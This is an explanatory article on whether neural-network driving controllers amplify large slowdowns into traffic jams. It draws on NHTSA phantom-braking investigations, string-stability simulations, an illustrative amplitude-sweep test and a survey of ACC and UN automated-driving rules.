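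Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it did not rule out a defect.

The braking occurred only when Tesla's cruise control or its more advanced driver-assistance systems were on. Tesla's data partly matched its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Such systems use neural networks to interpret camera images, so a learned component may have been at fault. But NHTSA does not name a cause, and misreading a shadow is a different fault from a learned driving policy that brakes too hard.

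NHTSA has also investigated unprompted braking in Honda cars, and the suspected cause is the automatic emergency brake. NHTSA had 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord when it widened that investigation in April 2024 to 2.99 million vehicles (Quartz, *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*). In January 2025, it upgraded a smaller investigation of the Insight and Passport. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) lists that investigation as pending, with no recall.

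| | Tesla Model 3 and Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 695,000 | 2.99 million | 295,125 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 |
| Complaints per 1,000 vehicles | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Complaints alleging a crash | 0 | 31 | 3 |
| Date of figures | June 2026 | April 2024 | January 2025 |

These counts are a poor measure of how often cars brake for nothing. NHTSA does not verify complaints, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) notes, and Tesla complaints rose around the time of a recall and news reports. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. In early 2022, Tesla had released two software updates aimed at the problem, but some drivers may have stopped reporting it.

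### Is a false alarm large enough to start a jam?

The typical reported drop in speed is 4.5 to 8.9 m/s. In simulations by Molnar and Orosz, drivers 44.4 metres apart recovered from a slowdown of 6 m/s but jammed after one of 8 m/s, so only drops near the upper end of the reported range would start a jam there. With drivers 55 metres apart, the threshold for a jam was between 15 and 16 m/s, well above the typical range. In the 2009 model with a half-second delay, the threshold was about 9 m/s for braking that lasted 2.5 seconds.

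A false alarm could therefore plausibly start a jam on a nearly full motorway, but probably not on a quieter one. In an analysis cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer, about a third of the reported events happened on two-lane roads or highways rather than motorways, for example as an oncoming truck approached.

For a rough estimate of frequency at the I-24 camera site, suppose all 150,000 vehicles that pass each day were Teslas of this kind, each driving 50 km a day. At the average reporting rate during the investigation, the 6.75 km of road would have about one reported event every two days. If drivers reported only one event in a hundred, the actual number would be almost 50 a day. That is still modest compared with the 36 to 166 waves per lane that Ji and colleagues counted there each morning.

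NHTSA's summary does not mention traffic jams. It reports that the braking did not bring following vehicles close enough to cause a collision. But a following driver avoids a collision by braking too, which is how a wave starts. The wave may become a jam only dozens of cars further back, when the Tesla is far down the road. To trace a jam to the Tesla, researchers would have to match its braking log with camera recordings of the traffic behind it.

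An automated car can also create a perturbation without a false alarm, by merging into a short gap. In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) trained a network to merge in simulated traffic. Its score falls by 1 for a collision and by up to 0.015 for each tenth of a second that the car behind brakes. Three seconds of full braking by that car therefore lowers the score by 0.45, less than half the penalty for a collision. There is no penalty for braking by cars further back. Lin, Xie and Liu did not measure waves, but they warn that a policy trained in simple simulated traffic may do much worse in realistic traffic. They varied the simulated drivers during training to reduce that risk.

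### A network that copes with 4 m/s but not 7

The clearest evidence that a learned controller can respond differently to light and hard braking comes from a simulation by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. They put a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a line of automated and human-driven cars, made the speed oscillate once every 15 seconds, and recorded the largest gain between any two neighbouring cars.

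| Controller | Amplitude 4 m/s | Amplitude 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| Policy from an earlier stability method | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
| Retrained and verified policy | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

The frequency is the same in both columns, so the original policy's gain depends on the size of the perturbation. A linear controller would have the same gain in both. At an amplitude of 4 m/s the policy is almost neutral, and even 100 cars in a row with that gain would enlarge the oscillation by only 12 per cent. Engineers could not predict the result at 7 m/s from a test at 4 m/s.

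Zhou and colleagues calculate the gain from speed deviations over the whole run, so a car that stays away from its steady speed for a long time also gets a high value. The gain of 4.6 therefore doesn't mean that a car slowed by 4.6 times 7 m/s, or 32 m/s, which is more than the speed of most cars. The two cars with the largest gain may also have been further back, where the oscillation was already smaller.

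Zhou and colleagues do not explain the jump. One possibility is a limit on acceleration, which caused overshoot in the Openpilot study described earlier. To follow the oscillation exactly, a car needs to accelerate at up to 1.7 m/s² when the amplitude is 4 m/s and 2.9 m/s² when it is 7 m/s. Another possibility is that training included few deep slowdowns. The paper reports only two amplitudes, so it is unclear where between 4 and 7 m/s the gain starts to rise steeply.

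### How retraining removed the amplification

Zhou and colleagues retrained the policy together with a second network, called a certificate. The certificate gives each car i a number V_i, which is zero in steady driving and grows as the car departs from it. The numbers have to satisfy

V_i(next step) ≤ Σ γ_ij V_j(now) + ψ|d_i|, with Σ γ_ij ≤ 1 − ε

The sums run over car i and the neighbours it responds to. The weights γ_ij describe how strongly each of them affects car i, d_i is any outside disturbance, ψ scales its effect, and ε is a small positive margin. Without a disturbance, the largest V in the line falls to at most 1 − ε times its previous value at every step, however many cars there are. With ε = 0.05, less than 8 per cent of the original value remains after 50 steps.

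A program called a verifier then searches a whole range of driving states for any that break the rule. Zhou and colleagues added points near each violation to the training data and repeated the process until the verifier found none. For the line of cars, this took two rounds. An extra training term kept the new policy close to the original.

The result shows that a neural network controller does not have to amplify harder slowdowns. But the proof covers only a limited range of states and assumes that the real vehicles stay close to a learned model of their motion. The proof also bounds the largest deviation in a line of any length, but does not establish that every gain is below 1. The gains in the table come from simulation.

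### A network that learned to drive like people

A network can also amplify small perturbations. In *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked a large language model five times how a driver would accelerate or brake in each of 10,000 invented situations. They then trained a small network, KIDL, on the most common answers.

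An early version already had a training term that encouraged sensible responses, such as accelerating more when the gap is longer. These help a single car settle behind a steady leader, but a line of these cars was string unstable at every steady speed.

Wang and colleagues then added a penalty for failing the linear test, which is the condition α + 2β > 2V′ from the second section with the constants replaced by the slopes of the network's response. At a penalty weight of 0.6, the network matched recorded human driving best but was still unstable. At 0.9, it was stable at every steady speed and matched human driving slightly less well. A network trained only to imitate people may therefore learn to amplify perturbations as people do.

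To check the result, Wang and colleagues simulated a line of 100 identical cars travelling at 5 m/s. The lead car slowed by 1.5 m/s over three seconds and then returned to its original speed. The dip in speed grew along the line with the early version and shrank with the final one.

That test doesn't show how the final network handles hard braking. In the invented situations, the speed difference between the two cars never exceeded 5 m/s, and it was below 4 m/s in about 97 per cent of them. If the car ahead suddenly slowed by 8 m/s, the network would be in a situation outside its training data. Zhou and colleagues also think the linear method that Wang and colleagues used is too inaccurate to guarantee string stability.

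### From a small dip to a jam

A perturbation can grow quickly along a line of cars. *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times* (2021) gives an example in which the first car slows slightly and the seventh has to stop.

If every car has the same gain g, the number of cars it takes to enlarge a dip from A₀ to the critical amplitude A_c is

n = ln(A_c/A₀) / ln g

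The table uses a critical amplitude of 8 m/s, at which the simulated drivers spaced 44.4 metres apart jammed. The gain of 1.23 is the average measured along the line of seven production cars with ACC.

| Gain per car | Cars needed from 2 m/s | From 4 m/s | From 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0011 | 1,261 | 631 | 262 |
| 1.05 | 29 | 15 | 6 |
| 1.10 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.23 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

In mixed traffic, human drivers may undo some of this growth. Suppose they have a gain of 0.95 for small dips and automated cars have a gain of 1.10. On average, a dip then shrinks along the line if fewer than 35 per cent of the cars are automated. If the automated cars' gain is 1.23, the limit is 20 per cent.

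In metastable traffic, the average can be misleading. The human drivers damp a dip only while it is below the critical amplitude. If a single run of automated cars takes it above that, the people behind enlarge it further. At a gain of 1.10, eight automated cars in a row are enough to turn a dip of 4 m/s into one of more than 8 m/s. If cars are randomly mixed, the chance that a given car and the seven behind it are all automated is:

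- 1 in 390,000 at a penetration rate of 20 per cent
- 1 in 15,000 at 30 per cent
- 1 in 60 at 60 per cent

A penetration rate of 30 per cent is below the 35 per cent limit, but with 150,000 vehicles a day it would still produce about ten such runs daily. Most would not set off a jam, because a run would also have to meet a large enough dip while traffic is already metastable.

### Many cars with the same software

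Cars of different makes tend to amplify different oscillations, so they partly compensate for one another. Ten identical cars, each with a gain of 1.10 for a given oscillation, amplify it by a factor of 2.6. Replacing five of them with cars whose gain for that oscillation is 0.95 reduces the factor to 1.2.

Cars with the same software may also make the same mistake in the same place. If the shadow of a bridge makes one of them brake, it could do the same to the next. The second car would then brake for the shadow while already slowing for the car ahead, and the two drops in speed could add up. No source documents such a jam, so this is only an inference from the complaints about shadows.

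A software update can improve or worsen the braking of a whole fleet within days, whereas human drivers don't all change how they brake in the same week. The Tesla investigation offers possible examples of both effects, since the problem's onset partly coincided with the switch to cameras alone, and complaints fell in the years after the 2022 updates.

A policy that works well in one vehicle may work badly when many vehicles use it, as happened with the Flow-type network in the simulations by Poudel and colleagues.

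### How automated cars could lower the threshold

Shorter gaps let more cars use a road but also bring drivers closer to the headways at which they amplify disturbances. In the simulations by Molnar and Orosz, increasing flow by 7 per cent roughly halved the critical amplitude. *Emergent Traffic Jams* similarly argues that technology that controls traffic flow, if it works, pushes traffic closer to the critical point and makes jams harder to predict. Controllers that smooth small waves could therefore leave a motorway fuller and more vulnerable to a rare large disturbance.

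In road tests, Szaksz and colleagues saw lasting oscillations when their automated car, which had a hand-designed controller, followed the car ahead more closely. In Kerner's simulation of a road with only automated cars, traffic broke down after six extra cars joined, but the road was already almost full.

Longer gaps in front of automated cars can also cause trouble, because at a given density they leave less road for the other cars. In *Cellular Automata Simulating Experimental Properties of Traffic Flows*, free flow is metastable between 21 and 23 vehicles per kilometre, a difference of only 4.1 metres of road per vehicle. If 10 per cent of the cars are automated, each would have to take up 37 metres more than the average to reduce the other cars' spacing from the average at 21 vehicles per kilometre to the average at 23. If 30 per cent are automated, 10 metres each would be enough, which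 is about 0.4 seconds at 26.5 m/s. The automated cars might still prevent jams if they damped perturbations enough to compensate for the other cars' reduced spacing.

Other drivers will also move into long gaps. Suppose an automated car at 26.5 m/s keeps a headway of 66 metres, and a car 5 metres long pulls into the middle of it. Both cars now have a headway of 30.5 metres, where the B drivers of the second section amplify even small perturbations. To restore its old headway, the automated car has to fall back by 35.5 metres. How far its speed drops depends on how quickly it does so:

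| Time taken to reopen the gap | Largest drop in speed |
|---|---|
| 10 s | 7.1 m/s |
| 20 s | 3.6 m/s |
| 60 s | 1.2 m/s |

These figures assume that the speed falls and recovers at a steady rate. A drop of 7.1 m/s is within the range where the simulated line went from recovery to a jam, whereas a drop of 1.2 m/s is small. Which slowdown a learned controller chooses depends on its reward. A heavy penalty for short gaps favours the quick, deep slowdown, and a heavy penalty for braking favours the slow, shallow one.

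### Are human drivers any better?

In most published tests, learned controllers damp waves, as the previous section described. Other simulations also favour automation. In *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay* (2025), a small perturbation faded faster when more of the vehicles were automated. But part of this benefit comes from the model's assumption that automated vehicles have a higher critical density than human-driven ones. In *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road* (2025), a half-second reaction delay made waves appear sooner among simulated human drivers, but one car with the hand-designed FollowerStopper still kept traffic close to uniform speed.

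But waves form in most of these tests even without automated cars, so the results are weak evidence about metastable traffic.

The stronger argument for automation is that human driving can set off phantom jams. *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) attributes these jams to drivers who sometimes behave irrationally or spontaneously. *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) cites an estimate that up to half of all traffic jams have no distinct cause, and identifies the uneven speeds of human drivers as the trigger of phantom jams. But its review of earlier work concludes that driving automation can cause them too.

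Human drivers also brake about as hard as an automated car does in a typical false alarm. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds brakes at 3.4 m/s², and Poudel and colleagues found braking of up to around 3 m/s² in their I-24 sample. An automated car that brakes for no reason once a year could still start fewer jams than the driver it replaces, if that driver brakes sharply every week while looking at a phone. Comparing them would require knowing how many times per kilometre of dense traffic each slows by more than the critical amplitude. NHTSA's complaint counts don't give this rate for automated cars, nor do the published I-24 wave counts give it for human drivers.

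## Must tests of learned controllers vary the size of the perturbation?

They should, if the controller will drive in traffic dense enough to be metastable and nobody has proved how it responds to deep slowdowns. The argument rests on three premises:

- Tests in steady driving or with small perturbations can't distinguish stable from metastable flow.
- A neural network's response need not be proportional to the perturbation.
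- Perturbations near the critical amplitude occur in real traffic.

The premise about small perturbations is nearly true by definition, because a small enough perturbation dies out in both stable and metastable flow. Drivers S and B from the second section both pass the linear test, but only B drivers can end up in a lasting jam. Testing at many densities helps somewhat because it shows where traffic is unstable. Metastable traffic often occurs at densities next to the unstable range, though Kiss and colleagues found that it doesn't always. Such testing doesn't show how far the metastable range extends or how hard a driver must brake to start a jam.

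Many neural networks do not respond in proportion to a perturbation because they consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. This divides the possible inputs into regions, and the network's output is linear within each one. A small dip in speed usually keeps the inputs within one region, where doubling the dip doubles the change in acceleration. A large dip moves them into other regions, which have different slopes and where training data may have been sparse. These differences do not necessarily make large dips harder to damp. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the original policy amplified deep oscillations far more than moderate ones, but the retrained policy damped both about equally.

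The premise about real traffic is the least certain. Some Tesla drivers reported false alarms that slowed the car enough to start a jam in simulations, but nobody has measured the critical amplitude on a motorway or counted how often single cars slow by that much in dense free flow.

### Gain at every amplitude

Suppose the speed of the car ahead varies by A sin ωt around a steady value. If the following car is linear, its own speed varies by gA sin(ωt + φ), where φ is a phase shift. The gain g depends on the frequency ω but not on the amplitude A, so engineers can test at one amplitude and know the gain at all others. The worst case is then a single number, the highest gain over all frequencies.

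A nonlinear car needs a table of gains, g(A, ω), with a row for each amplitude and a column for each frequency. Along a line of identical cars, the amplitude changes from one car to the next as

Aₙ₊₁ = g(Aₙ, ω) Aₙ

Each car receives a perturbation of a different amplitude, so each can have a different gain even though all run the same software. If the gain is below 1 for small amplitudes and above 1 for large ones, perturbations smaller than the amplitude where the gain crosses 1 shrink along the line, and larger ones grow.

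Hand-designed controllers can be nonlinear too. Qin (2022), in *A Nonlinear Car-following Controller Design Inspired By Human-driving Behaviors to Increase Comfort*, describes one that matches an ordinary linear controller near steady driving but responds less than proportionally to large errors. One of its terms is

a_max · (2/π) arctan(π k S / 2a_max)

Here S is the difference between the speed the controller aims for and the car's own speed, k sets the strength of the response, and a_max limits it. With illustrative values of k = 0.5 per second and a_max = 2 m/s², the term compares with a linear one as follows:

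| Speed error S | Linear term, kS | Qin's term | Share of the linear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.48 m/s² | 95% |
| 2 m/s | 1.0 m/s² | 0.85 m/s² | 85% |
| 4 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 1.28 m/s² | 64% |
| 8 m/s | 4.0 m/s² | 1.61 m/s² | 40% |
| 16 m/s | 8.0 m/s² | 1.80 m/s² | 22% |

A second term, which prevents collisions, grows with the square of the closing speed. With 40 metres to spare, it adds 0.2 m/s² of braking at a closing speed of 4 m/s, 0.8 at 8 m/s and 3.2 at 16 m/s. As a slowdown deepens, the first term therefore becomes relatively weaker and the second relatively stronger. A test with a 1 m/s dip in speed would hardly show either change.

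Qin has a good reason for the weaker response. Sensors sometimes detect a "ghost" vehicle for a few seconds, and a linear controller may brake hard for it even when it appears far away. Qin's controller would coast and then speed up again, so it may create fewer perturbations, but its gain still has to be measured for real slowdowns of each size.

Recent work on neural networks usually breaks down gain by frequency but not by the size of the perturbation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SSP-DMGTimeNet*, trained a network to predict how five cars in a line will move over the next three seconds, and penalised predictions in which speed changes grew along the line. On one set of motorway recordings, only 0.65 per cent of the predictions exceeded the limit on growth. Slight speed changes and hard braking count equally in that percentage, so the failures could all be among the deep slowdowns.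 Three seconds is also too short to contain the slow oscillations that ACC cars amplify most.

### A worked test

The test needs a simulated leader, followed by one car with the learned controller and then 50 human drivers who all use driver B's rule. After a minute of steady driving, the leader brakes at 4 m/s² until it has lost 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 m/s, holds the lower speed for three seconds and speeds up again. The engineer runs this at 15, 17 and 20 cars per kilometre, then repeats every run with a human driver in place of the learned controller.

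Two results matter in each run. The gain is the learned car's largest drop in speed divided by the leader's largest drop. The outcome is whether the last of the 50 drivers are back in smooth flow after ten minutes or are still in stop-and-go motion.

All the gains in this table are invented for illustration:

| Leader's dip | Gain at 15 cars/km | Gain at 17 cars/km | Gain at 20 cars/km | Dip passed on at 20 cars/km | Outcome at 20 cars/km |
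|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.9 m/s | recovery |
| 2 m/s | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.8 m/s | recovery |
| 4 m/s | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 4.0 m/s | recovery |
| 8 m/s | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 10.4 m/s | jam |
| 16 m/s | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 22.4 m/s | jam |

Suppose the critical amplitude for the human drivers is 7 m/s at 20 cars per kilometre and 15.5 m/s at 17. These values are also illustrative, but they lie within the limits that Molnar and Orosz found for B drivers at about the same densities. At 15 cars per kilometre, suppose the line recovers from all five dips, so the sweep shows only that the critical amplitude is above 16 m/s.

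With a human in the learned car's place, the line at 20 cars per kilometre would also recover from 4 m/s and jam after 8 m/s. Dips that double at each step are too coarse to show a difference, so the engineer has to try values in between. Halving the interval four times locates the threshold to within 0.25 m/s. If the gain rises evenly between the measured dips, and only the depth of the dip matters to the drivers behind, the critical amplitudes are:

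| Density | Human drivers only | Predicted from the gain at 1 m/s | With the learned car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 cars/km | 15.5 m/s | 18.2 m/s | 13.5 m/s |
| 20 cars/km | 7.0 m/s | 7.8 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

The small-perturbation test gets the direction of the effect wrong. The learned car lowers the threshold from 7.0 to 6.1 m/s, but its gain of 0.90 in that test suggests that it protects the drivers behind it and raises the threshold to 7.8 m/s.

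Several learned cars in a row would amplify a dip in speed more than one would. At 20 cars per kilometre, a dip of 5 m/s grows to 5.4, 5.9, 6.8 and then 8.2 m/s behind four of them, which is enough to start a jam. If the gain had stayed at its first value of 1.075, the dip would have reached only 6.7 m/s. In a very long run of such cars, any dip above 4 m/s, where the gain crosses 1, would eventually grow past the threshold.

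The final step is to compare these thresholds with perturbations on real roads. The reported Tesla false alarms typically slow the car by 4.5 to 8.9 m/s. If they were spread evenly over that range, which is a guess, 43 per cent would exceed a threshold of 7.0 m/s and 64 per cent would exceed one of 6.1 m/s. A threshold 13 per cent lower would then mean that about 50 per cent more of them could start a jam. A serious comparison would replace the guess with real counts of slowdowns.

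On the open line used here, other drivers keep their usual headways whatever the learned car does, so the test leaves out the effect of long gaps on those headways. Repeating the sweep on a ring with a fixed number of cars would include it.

### Objections to testing by amplitude

There is also reason to vary the duration of a slowdown as well as its depth. A dip of 8 m/s for two seconds and one of 4 m/s for four seconds both take 16 metres of headway from a follower who has not yet reacted, but they may have different outcomes. Testing three durations triples the number of runs, and a search program could look for the shallowest dip of any shape that still causes a jam. Varying only the duration would leave the original gap in testing, because a long, shallow dip can keep a network on the same flat piece as a small-perturbation test does.

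A more serious difficulty is that the critical amplitude depends on how the simulated humans drive. Training those drivers on real recordings doesn't solve the problem. In *One-parametric bifurcation analysis of data-driven car-following models*, Petersik, Panja and Dijkstra (2021) trained networks to imitate the drivers in Sugiyama's ring experiment. Depending on the random numbers used to start training, some networks produced crashes, some never produced a jam and some produced realistic jams.

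This problem affects the learned car's own gain less, because engineers can measure that gain on a track behind a robotic lead car, without a model of human drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues have already varied the lead car's dip in speed this way for production ACC. For the line behind, engineers can use several driver models and report how much the learned car changes the threshold in each. A controller that lowers the threshold in every model is a concern even if the threshold differs between models. If the drivers in the line differ, the outcome near the threshold will also vary from run to run, so the useful figure is the dip after which half the runs end in a jam.

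Engineers might skip the sweep and instead require a wide margin in the linear test. This can work when all drivers follow the same formula. S drivers exceed the minimum of 1.2 by more than B drivers do, and only S drivers are safe from lasting jams. But learning how much margin is enough required computing the full nonlinear chart, and no such chart exists for a new network. Two of the policies Zhou and colleagues tested had nearly the same gain at 4 m/s, just below 1, but only one still damped the oscillation at 7 m/s. Both margins were thin, however, so a wide one might be enough.

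The last objection is that money should go to crash safety first, because crashes kill people and jams mostly waste time. The simulated sweep costs little, though. Five dips at three densities, with and without the learned car, make 30 runs. Repeating these with 20 random sets of drivers, three durations and three driver models makes 5,400, which is an hour and a half of computing if each run takes a second. The same runs also record the shortest gaps and times to collision. Because crash safety does matter more, a controller should not lose marks for hard braking that is needed to avoid a collision.

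### Can a proof replace the sweep?

A proof that covers perturbations of every size would remove the need to test the controller at each size. *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar, 2026) partly achieves this with a recurrent equilibrium network, a network with memory whose structure lets engineers limit its gain. After each round of training, a program moves the network's weights to the nearest values that satisfy the limit.

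A conventional controller sets the car's basic response. An observer estimates disturbances, such as a wrong value for the car's mass, and cancels them. The network adds a correction for whatever error remains.

Delgado and colleagues measure the size of a signal by squaring its value at every time step, adding the squares and taking the square root. Let x be the size of the car's deviation from steady following, μ the size of the network's correction and δ the size of the remaining error. The conventional part and the network then satisfy

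x ≤ γ_d (μ + δ) and μ ≤ γ_m (x + δ)

Each inequality contains the other's result, because the correction affects the car and the car's motion affects the correction. Substituting the second into the first gives

x ≤ [γ_d (1 + γ_m) / (1 − γ_d γ_m)] δ, provided that γ_d γ_m < 1

This is an example of the small-gain condition, which requires the two gains around a loop to multiply to less than 1. If γ_d = 2, the network's limit γ_m must stay below 0.5. With γ_m = 0.3, the deviation can't exceed 6.5 times the remaining error, compared with twice the error without the network. A larger γ_m gives the network more freedom but weakens the guarantee, even if actual driving improves. But γ_m applies to inputs of any size, so the network can't suddenly respond out of proportion to a deep slowdown.

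Delgado and colleagues use a stricter condition of the same kind to prove that a disturbance in a line of these cars stays below a fixed multiple of its original size, however long the line is. That multiple is greater than 1 once the network's correction is included, so the proof allows some growth. The proof also gives little information about depth, because its measure of size combines depth and duration. A signal of 4 units for four seconds has the same size as one of 8 units for one second, although the second is twice as deep.

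Three assumptions limit what the proof means on a motorway:

- The engine and brakes carry out every command exactly, with no upper limit. Real cars reach their limits in deep slowdowns, which is where an amplitude test matters most.
- Every following car uses the same kind of controller. There are no human drivers in the model.
- Each car receives data from the car ahead by radio, which a human-driven car usually doesn't send.

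The experiment used three small vehicles, each nominally 4 kg, that exchanged data over Wi-Fi. With the network, errors in relative speed fell by 33 per cent for the first follower and 30 per cent for the second, and spacing errors fell by 41 and 12 per cent. These figures describe how well the cars followed a set speed profile, and Delgado and colleagues did not break them down by depth of slowdown.

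A stronger proof could replace some of the tests at different amplitudes. If engineers could prove that a controller never slows more than the car ahead, whatever the size or shape of the slowdown and accounting for the controller's braking limits, they would not have to measure its gain at each amplitude. They would still need to simulate the human drivers behind it, because those drivers can turn even a reduced slowdown into a jam.

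### Mapping where a network's traffic jams

Bifurcation analysis, which Molnar and Orosz used to find the threshold for their driver model, also works on a trained network. Petersik and colleagues applied it to one of the networks that had produced jams. The network calculates a car's acceleration from its own headway and speed and those of the two cars ahead. They simulated 22 cars on a ring road, each driven by a copy of this network, and varied the length of the road.

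A network has no short equation to analyse, so they summarised the state of the traffic with a single number, the spread of the headways. They ran short simulations, measured how that number changed, and used the result to calculate where it would settle. Then they altered the length of the ring slightly and repeated the process, starting from the previous solution.

| Length of ring | Cars per km | Behaviour of the network's traffic |
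|---|---|---|
| Below 196 m | Above 112 | Free flow only |
| 196 to 215 m | 102 to 112 | Metastable |
| 215 to 235 m | 94 to 102 | Unstable |
| 235 to 256 m | 86 to 94 | Metastable |
| Above 256 m | Below 86 | Free flow only |

A network trained on real driving can therefore have metastable ranges that nobody designed. The borders of these ranges are uncertain, because the model Huang and Hu fitted to the same experiment has a similar lower range but an upper range at much higher densities. Petersik and colleagues trained their network on only one of the 22 drivers and chose it partly because it formed jams, so they call the result a proof of concept.

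Their method did not find the unstable oscillation that separates recovery from a jam, so the critical amplitude in the two metastable ranges is unknown. Such a threshold can be calculated for models defined by a formula. *Equation-Free Analysis of Macroscopic Behavior in Traffic and Pedestrian Flow* (2014) traces the unstable state for one such model and derives from it the size of disturbance needed to turn a stable jam back into free flow. It also finds that a low enough speed limit leaves free flow as the only stable state.

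The densities in the training data also affect the map. In a separate test, Petersik and colleagues trained networks on the output of a known traffic model so that they could check the answer. A network trained on a wide range of densities reproduced the borders of the unstable range fairly well. Another, trained without data from near the borders, overestimated the density at one border by more than 50 per cent.

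This analysis, like most of its kind, assumes identical drivers who make no random errors. Huang and Hu likewise gave every driver the same constants, averaged from 22 real drivers, and switched off the noise. Mixed traffic would need a new map for each share of automated vehicles and each arrangement of the cars. Engineers could still use a rough map to choose densities for the sweep, since a test at 70 cars per kilometre would not detect metastability in a network that is metastable only above 86.

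### What the rules require

None of the main standards and regulations appears to require testing how a slowdown grows in the traffic behind a car. Most concern the car's own collisions, its sensors and the person in the driving seat.

The international standard for ACC is ISO 15622. The table of contents of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018) lists four performance tests: automatic stopping, detection range, telling one vehicle from another, and following a vehicle through a curve. A system can pass all four and still amplify braking. ISO members are voting on a draft fourth edition. Its summary covers the control strategy, the driver's controls, reactions to failure and performance tests, but does not mention the traffic behind the vehicle.

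UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver look away from the road, and Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems that the driver must supervise. Under Regulation 157, a car that has kept its required distance must not hit a vehicle ahead that brakes at full strength. A car can meet that requirement and still slow down more than the vehicle ahead when that vehicle brakes more gently. Regulation 171 mostly concerns keeping the driver attentive and the system within its limits. A controller that amplifies slowdowns could therefore probably win approval under either regulation.

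On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the newest rules, which are the first global ones for fully autonomous vehicles. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which also suits countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own cars.

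These rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, and monitoring of cars in use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A manufacturer could include an amplitude sweep in that evidence.

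The rules also require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News (2026). That benchmark may be too low for traffic flow, because competent human drivers create stop-and-go waves too.

The UN rules come closest to the subject in a paragraph of the draft regulation about "unreasonable disruption to traffic". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal under which normal interactions would not break this rule even if other road users have to adapt their speed, for example when an automated car joins from a ramp or slows for a traffic light. A controller that repeatedly turned light braking into jams might count as unreasonable disruption, but an authority would need a way to measure the effect, such as the gain at several amplitudes.

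The European Union's rules for automated driving systems, on EUR-Lex, have much the same structure. They require a safety management system and data from cars in use, and they set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging a manufacturer's simulations. A sweep of perturbation sizes would fit naturally into the scenarios.

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the American public about the draft global regulation's technical merit, possible conflicts with American safety standards and effects on innovation. As a party to the underlying agreement, the United States is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the text, or to explain in writing why it can't. In the meantime, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA investigates defects after complaints, as it did with Tesla's false alarms.

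Monitoring could supply some of the missing measurements without a new test. If automated cars record their own speed and that of the car ahead, a manufacturer could calculate the gain for every slowdown its fleet meets, sort the results by how much speed was lost, and check whether the cars amplify large slowdowns while damping small ones. Regulators still have time to ask for those figures, because the drafting group has requested authority to amend both UN texts, with final proposals due by January 2029 according to GlobalAutoRegs.
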